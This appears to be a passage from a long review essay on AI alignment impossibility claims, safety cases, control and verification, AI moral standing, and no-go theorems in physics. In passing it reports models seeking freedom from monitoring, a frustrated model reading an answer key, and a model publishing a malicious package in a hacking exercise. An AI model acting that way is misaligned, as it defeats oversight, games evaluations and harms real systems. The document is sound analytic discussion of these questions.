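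Quarantine is a helpful comparison. Officials may confine an innocent traveller if she might carry a deadly disease and nobody can test her for it. Most people accept this when the danger is serious, no milder measure would work, and the officials will release her once she tests negative.

Bradley and Saad are sceptical of the similar defence that treating Emma ethically would put humanity at risk, because people have often excused atrocities against outsiders as necessary for their own group. They also deny that Emma's makers can plead self-defence, since the makers knowingly created the danger, whereas the health officials did not infect the traveller. Still, they do not say that aligning such an AI could never be justified, and Schwitzgebel would allow an exception if one safe and aligned AI were the only way to save humanity.

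Even if the defence works, it justifies less than developers might want. Quarantine restricts what the traveller may do, but it gives nobody the right to make her want to be confined. An AI could likewise accept being shut down while keeping other desires and some way to object. The defence also assumes that somebody is working on a way to verify the AI's values. If nobody can ever do this for a powerful AI, as some impossibility claims imply, the quarantine would never end. Anyone who believes this and also expects such an AI to have moral standing has a strong reason not to create it.

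Deference also has a downside for people. Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026), in *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk*, trained language models on different sets of principles. One set drew on Aristotle's ethics and encouraged honesty, justice, autonomy and a sense of self-worth. Another drew on his notorious account of the "natural slave" and encouraged obedience to humans.

| Principles | Traits that would be dangerous in a very powerful AI | Help with harmful requests, such as making weapons |
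|---|---|---|
| Virtuous | Increased with more training | Especially low |
| Subordinate | Lowest | Highest |

The result for dangerous traits follows partly from the study's design, because the virtuous principles call for autonomy and the tests count a desire for freedom from constant monitoring as a danger. The result still supports Schwitzgebel's factual premise that self-respect and safety, as he defines it, are in tension. The result for harmful requests is more useful to developers, because it suggests that a model trained to defer to people will also defer to criminals.

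### What research can and cannot add

Research on AI consciousness and interests bears on the premise that an AI has moral standing. Jhaveri and colleagues study "functional welfare", which is welfare-like behaviour that varies with a model's representation of how well it is doing at its goals. They distinguish this from moral status. When they repeatedly rejected answers from Google's Gemma 3 27B, the model showed more frustration on several measures and broke more rules, and its rate of reading an answer key rose by 38 percentage points. This is evidence that something in the model works rather like frustration, but it leaves open whether the model feels anything.

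Researchers could also find out whether a model had stable wants before a round of training, and whether its case is therefore more like Iris's or Nora's. But no experiment can show that shaping a being's values is wrong. Suppose researchers proved that Nora was conscious and had minded losing her music. A utilitarian could accept both findings and still approve of what her developers did, if she and everyone else were happier afterwards. The dispute would then be about whether happiness is all that matters, and philosophers would have to argue it with cases like Beth's.

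Alignment training can also make the evidence about an AI's moral standing less reliable. Jhaveri and colleagues cite a finding by Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders that a small amount of preference training removed Gemma's frustration at rejection. Such training might remove the state itself or only the signs of it. Bradley and Saad point out that a company has more incentive to prevent the appearance of suffering than suffering itself. Researchers who want to know whether a model minds its work should therefore examine its internal states as well as its words, and start before training has shaped what it says about that work.

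## Where the positions part, and what would settle each dispute

No experiment can settle whether shaping an AI's values wrongs it. Similarly, the evidence offered for the claims that alignment is impossible or not yet good enough doesn't fully establish them.

| Claim | Formal result | Experiment or incident | Normative argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment is impossible | Can establish that nothing meets a stated definition. Can only suggest that looser definitions are hard to meet. Cannot touch whether the definition is the one that matters. | Can establish, by one example, that something is possible. Can only suggest, by repeated failure, that it is not. Cannot touch methods nobody has tried. | Can establish which standard a system ought to meet. Can only suggest that a target is hard to specify, because people disagree about it. Cannot touch whether anyone can meet it. |
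| Present methods are inadequate | Can establish that a method gives no guarantee. Can only suggest where it will fail. Cannot touch how often it fails in use. | Can establish that a particular system fails in particular conditions. Can only suggest how it behaves elsewhere. Cannot touch how much failure is acceptable. | Can establish how much failure a use should allow. Can only suggest which failures to test for first. Cannot touch the actual failure rate. |
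| Aligning AI is illegitimate | Can establish that no procedure meets a given set of fairness conditions. Can only suggest that every procedure will leave somebody with a complaint. Cannot touch which condition to give up. | Can establish the facts a moral argument relies on. Can only suggest that somebody suffers a wrong. Cannot touch the moral premise. | Can establish who may decide, for anyone who accepts the premises. Can only suggest which procedure would work in practice. Cannot touch whether alignment works. |

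Rice's theorem shows that there is no universal verifier, but it doesn't show whether anyone needs one. A picture classifier with its output clipped between 0 and 1 refutes the claim that nobody can build a provably aligned system, while ten failed attempts with similar methods barely raise the probability that alignment is impossible. If Yampolskiy is right that people should accept no risk of extinction, powerful AI has to be perfect, but whether a system could meet that standard would still be an open question.

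The proof that filters cannot protect every possible model gives developers a good reason to attack their own filters, but it doesn't estimate how often those filters fail. The malicious package that Mythos 5 published showed that one model would attack real systems in one kind of exercise. Neither result settles whether one failure in a million uses is too many, because that depends on how much harm a failure does and how much risk people may impose on one another.

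Arrow's theorem shows that no voting method satisfies all five of his conditions, but a school committee still has to decide which one to drop. Evidence that people struggle to get around an assistant's refusals would suggest coercion only if combined with a moral premise about when restricting people is wrong. Schwitzgebel's argument from self-respect may convince someone that nobody should build a perfectly devoted servant, but it isn't evidence about whether training could produce one.

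### A guarantee or adequate confidence

Yampolskiy wants a guarantee, but many writers on AI regulation ask for less. *Safety Cases* (2024) defines a safety case as a structured rationale that a system is unlikely to cause significant harm in a particular setting. A developer might argue that the system cannot do such harm, that outside controls would stop it, that it is trustworthy, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe. *Affirmative safety* (2024) proposes requiring developers to present evidence that certain risks are below thresholds set by a regulator. Other dangerous industries already work this way. *Taking control* (2023) gives the example of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which accepts an increase of up to 0.1% in cancer rates near a reactor.

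The two sides are closer than they seem, because even a proof can't give certainty. If engineers prove that a system will never do harm, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the proof relies on a false assumption about the hardware or the world, the risk of harm could be as high as one in a thousand. Yampolskiy accepts the general point, writing in The Hill's *I'm an AI expert* that we can have only probabilistic confidence in the correctness of mathematical proofs. In *Impossibility Results in AI*, a survey of more than forty results, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) conclude that nobody can prove safety with 100% certainty but that "probabilistic guarantees are attainable", and they then ask how strong a guarantee is enough.

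Answering that question requires a moral agreement on a threshold and empirical evidence about whether safety cases are reliable enough to show that a system meets it. Researchers could gather that evidence by writing safety cases for many existing models and paying independent teams to try to prove them wrong. If one case in twenty were wrong, a safety case alone could not justify the claim that a system's risk was below one in a million, however careful its arithmetic. If the teams tried hard to refute thousands of cases and failed, Yampolskiy's demand for more would be much harder to defend.

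### Any system or a checkable one

Yampolskiy deliberately studies the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. He argues that anyone who could control that system could also control simpler ones. This is probably true, but many simpler systems may be controllable even if that one is not. He accepts that a fixed program for playing noughts and crosses is "in every sense fully controllable, explainable and safe". He adds that technological progress will eventually force people to face the hardest case. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether people can choose to stay with systems they can check.

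Gumbau Mezquita argues that limiting the systems doesn't help. He derives Agarwal's trilemma from his results about finite systems and concludes that it holds "in either the open or the bounded setting". For systems of a fixed size, this conclusion depends on the unproved assumption that P ≠ PSPACE. The trilemma doesn't apply in either setting to a verifier that only has to handle systems designed to be easy to check.

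*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) proves a related theorem. Beyond some level of complexity, measured by the length of the shortest program that produces a case, no fixed verifier can certify every case that complies with a policy. The paper therefore recommends moving towards verification based on proofs. For example, an AI system might have to supply a proof with every action, and the verifier would block any action without a valid one. The verifier would then only have to check proofs, which is usually much easier than finding them, but it would also block safe actions for which the system couldn't find a proof.

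Safety cases can allow for such designs. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes the claim that a system is safe outright from claims that it is safe under stated constraints or safe because its designers restricted its abilities.

Engineers could settle much of this dispute by building checkable systems and measuring how much useful work they do, which the theorems don't establish. If a checkable system could do 90% of what an unrestricted one does, a hospital might well prefer it. If it could do only 5%, competition would push developers towards systems that nobody can check, unless the law stopped them.

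### How much time and how many attempts

Yudkowsky wrote that people use "impossible" to mean either that something has been proved impossible from stated axioms or only that "I can't see any way to do that." He said he always used it in the second sense. Yampolskiy, who quotes him, wants to establish impossibility in the first, stricter sense. An argument that alignment won't be solved in time needs only the second, because a solution found after the first dangerous system appears would not help.

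The chance of solving alignment depends heavily on how many attempts developers get. If each serious attempt has an independent 20% chance of success, one attempt will probably fail, but ten have an 89% chance of including at least one success. Two people could agree about how hard each attempt is and still disagree about whether humanity will succeed. Carlsmith expects developers to learn a lot from attempts they can survive, while Yudkowsky expects new problems to appear in the first attempt where failure would be fatal.

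Researchers could partly test this by studying one generation of models, predicting how the next will behave in unfamiliar situations, and publishing the predictions before running the tests. If the predictions stayed accurate through large jumps in ability, survivable attempts would be good practice for dangerous ones. If they kept failing, Yudkowsky's position would be stronger. The evidence is mixed. Training Claude to give advice improved its behaviour in very different situations, but Anthropic's audits gave no warning of how badly its models would behave in the hacking exercises. No survivable test can include the last jump, to a system that could take over.

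Forecasters would have to estimate how much time is available. A pause helps only if it is long enough and alignment research continues during it. If the research needs ten more years and a dangerous system is four years away, a two-year pause still leaves the research four years short.

### Who has to prove what

In The Hill, Yampolskiy puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims the control problem is solvable. He argues elsewhere that computer scientists normally rule out that a problem is unsolvable before they invest in it. But the usual way to show a problem is solvable is to solve it, and nobody proved powered flight was possible before trying to build aeroplanes. Yudkowsky puts the burden on anyone who claims the problem is unsolvable. A claim that something can't be done covers every method anyone will ever think of, so a single counterexample refutes it.

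Remmelt Ellen thinks that machines would eventually drift away from human values. In *What do you mean with alignment is solvable in principle*, he complains that researchers often assert that alignment is solvable with one confident sentence, sometimes adding a loose analogy, and he asks them to define each term. One reply was that there are possible worlds where alignment is solved. Another was that a solution exists among all possible mathematical objects, whether or not humans can find it.

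The optimists' claim that alignment is solvable in principle is very weak. It would be true even if the only solution were a program too long for anybody to write down. This makes the claim easy to defend but of little practical use, and a poor reason to expect success. Anyone who denies it has to defend an extremely strong claim, that no possible program would solve the problem.

Much of the dispute comes from treating whether alignment is possible and whether a company may build a dangerous system as one question. If nobody has proved that alignment is possible or impossible, we should say that we don't know. Permission is a different matter, because the company would be imposing the risk on everyone else. In the discussion of *The control problem unsolved or unsolvable*, one participant insisted that a single action by an AI could be made extremely robust. The reply was "The burden of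 proof is on you", because a mistake might kill every living species. That risk is a good reason to forbid building the machine without strong evidence of safety, but it isn't evidence that the machine can't be safe.

*Taking control* proposes a law based on this reasoning, which would prohibit AI development above a threshold of computing power unless developers show that the work is safe. It objects that policies based on testing for dangerous abilities reverse the burden of proof, because they let companies keep scaling up until the danger has arrived. But it concedes that "AI experts do not know how to show affirmative safety", so for now the law would in effect ban all development above the threshold.

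To settle who bears this burden, people have to compare the harm of allowing a dangerous system with the harm of blocking a safe one. If the first harm would be a thousand times as great, a regulator should block any system with more than about a one in a thousand chance of being dangerous. If the two harms would be equal, the regulator should allow any system that is more likely safe than not. Many people who argue about the burden of proof are really disagreeing about how great these harms would be.

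### How to read an impossibility theorem

Physicists once concluded more from an impossibility proof than it showed. Quantum mechanics usually predicts only the probability of each measurement result. Einstein and others suspected that further facts, known as hidden variables, determine the result. In 1932 the mathematician John von Neumann published an argument that no hidden-variable theory could agree with quantum mechanics.

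His proof relies on a rule about adding quantities. In quantum mechanics, if one quantity is the sum of two others, its average over many measurements is the sum of their averages. Von Neumann required hidden variables to obey the same rule. But hidden variables fix each result exactly, so the rule would have to hold for single results as well as averages. Bell (1982), in *On the Impossible Pilot Wave*, shows with the spin of a particle why this can't happen. In suitable units, a measurement of the spin in any direction gives either +½ or −½. The spin along a diagonal is the sum of the spins in two perpendicular directions, divided by √2. So for some choice of signs we would need

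±½ = (±½ ± ½) / √2.

The right-hand side can only be 0 or about ±0.71, so the two sides are never equal. But the averages do add up. If a particle's spin points along the diagonal, the spin averages about 0.35 in each of the other two directions, and (0.35 + 0.35) / √2 is 0.5.

Bell explained in *On the Problem of Hidden Variables in Quantum Mechanics* (1966) that there is no reason to demand more than this. Measuring the spin in three directions takes three experiments with differently positioned magnets, and nobody can do them all at once on the same particle. David Bohm had already published a working theory of hidden variables in 1952. *Hidden Variables and Nonlocality in Quantum Mechanics* points out that the mathematics was valid but did not prove hidden variables impossible. Grete Hermann had found the same gap in 1935, yet many physicists kept treating the question as closed for three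 decades.

The philosophers Jeffrey Bub, in *Von Neumann's 'No Hidden Variables' Proof* (2010), and Dennis Dieks, in *Von Neumann's Impossibility Proof* (2018), still defend von Neumann, arguing that Bell misread him. On their reading, the rule defines what it means to add quantities that nobody can measure together, so a physicist cannot simply reject it. Mermin and Schack, in *Homer nodded* (2018), reply that another of von Neumann's assumptions already defines those sums, though Bohm's theory works whichever side is right about the history.

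Dardashti (2021) argues in *No-Go Theorems* that such a theorem shows that a goal conflicts with a set of assumptions, but not which of them to give up. A reader of an impossibility theorem about AI can therefore look for its definition of alignment, the class of systems it covers, its assumptions, and a premise that an engineer could reject.

| What to find | Von Neumann's proof | The containment theorem of Alfonseca and colleagues |
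|---|---|---|
| Definition of the goal | Hidden variables that fix every result | A controller that stops every harmful run and no harmless one |
| Class of systems | Any theory that agrees with quantum mechanics | Every program in every state of the world |
| Main assumption | Single results add up as averages do | A superintelligence can run any program and then act harmfully |
| Premise to refuse | The adding rule for single results | The ban on stopping harmless runs, or the access to harmful actions |
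| Cost of refusing it | None to the predictions of quantum mechanics | The loss of some useful runs or abilities |

How much a theorem matters in practice often depends on the class of systems in question. Cuffaro (2015), in *Reconsidering No-Go Theorems from a Practical Perspective*, argues that some striking results in physics lose their force when the question is about systems we can build.

Assumptions can also be hidden in the mathematics. In 1967 Sidney Coleman and Jeffrey Mandula proved that two kinds of symmetry in particle physics could be combined only in a trivial way. Dardashti recounts how, within a few years, three groups of physicists combined them using a more general algebra than the theorem had assumed. None of their original papers mentioned the theorem. *Impossibility theorems in AI* quotes a similar warning from the computer scientist Richard Lipton, who advises looking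 carefully outside the class of methods a proof rules out. He worries that such proofs are often careless about whether that class includes every possible approach.

Brcic and Yampolskiy sort impossibility results into five categories, which suggest where to look for a way around each one.

| Category | What stands in the way | Example | A possible way around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | No method of proof covers every case | Rice's theorem | Choose a program that is easy to verify |
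| Indistinguishability | Different causes produce the same data | A tea order that fits a love of tea or of coffee | Look inside the mind, or assume something about how people choose |
| Induction | Finite evidence fits many theories | A model that will start lying in 2030 | Use what we know about how training works |
| Trade-offs | Desirable properties conflict | Arrow's theorem | Decide which property to give up |
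| Intractability | The answer takes too long to compute | Exact checks of large neural networks | Check smaller parts, or certify only some inputs |

Their survey warns that some theorems are too specific or have implicit assumptions that limit their use. It says the claim that nobody could switch off an intelligent agent has been proved only under limited assumptions. It also says Yampolskiy's own proof that AI is uncontrollable covers only literal obedience to every order, and applies equally to controlling a human being, or even oneself.

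Some impossibility results still matter even when one of their premises can be rejected. Bell thought that proofs about local causality, roughly the principle that distant events can't influence each other instantly, remained important, and Bohm's theory is not a counterexample to them. Rejecting a premise can also require drastic changes. Yampolskiy's proposal to give each person their own simulated universe would remove the need to combine people's values into a collective choice, but few people would consider it a small sacrifice. Bell advised testing general reasoning against simple models, and this works well for AI too. A classifier with one readable parameter is enough to show that Agarwal's statistical argument covers only black-box testing.

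### Which remedies follow

Critics who agree that alignment is impossible often recommend different things, because each remedy needs premises beyond the claim itself.

| Remedy | Claim behind it | Further premises |
|---|---|---|
| Halt development | Alignment is impossible, or present methods are inadequate | Unaligned systems would do more harm than a halt, and somebody can enforce it |
| Use a different method | One class of methods cannot work | Another method is worth looking for |
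| Run diverse AI systems | Nobody can fully control any one system | The systems fail separately, and the good ones can stop the bad ones |
| Strengthen institutions | Aligned systems can still do harm together | Institutions can prevent the harm at an acceptable cost |
| Change who decides | Companies have no right to choose the rules | Somebody else has that right, and models will follow the new rules |

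The case for changing methods needs the least support. If we need a guarantee and a method can't provide one, that method alone is not enough. Whether to look for another method or abandon the project is a separate question.

The impossibility of perfect alignment justifies a halt only if the remaining risk is unacceptable, since nobody can make a perfectly safe car either. With the same premise, the claim that alignment is not yet good enough can also justify a halt. Even Yampolskiy doesn't treat a halt as the only conclusion. In The Hill, he says AI is very likely uncontrollable, but he also finds the case for a major safety effort compelling. Brcic and Yampolskiy recommend keeping people involved in an AI system's decisions and giving them a way to undo its actions.

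Yampolskiy agrees with Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues that nobody can fully control AI, but he argues that several AI systems are harder to make safe than one. The case for diverse systems depends heavily on what counts as failure. Suppose five AI systems each have an independent 10% chance of turning harmful. The chance that all five do is one in 100,000, but the chance that at least one does is 41%. Diversity therefore helps if the remaining systems can restrain a harmful one, and makes things worse if a single harmful system is enough for a catastrophe. Shared flaws further weaken the case for diversity. If there is a 1% chance that a fault in common training data makes all five harmful together, adding more systems trained on that data cannot bring the chance of total failure below 1%.

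The case for stronger institutions doesn't depend on alignment being impossible, since Großmann's argument for them applies even if every system is aligned. But each proposed institution still needs evidence that it would help. A badly designed permit system, for example, could slow down useful applications and miss the harmful ones.

The illegitimacy claim supports changing who decides only if the replacement has more right to decide. A citizens' assembly might have more right than a company to write a model's rules, but a government that censors its critics might have less. Even if alignment proved impossible, an assembly could decide whether anyone may build a powerful AI system, because that decision would not depend on the system's obedience.
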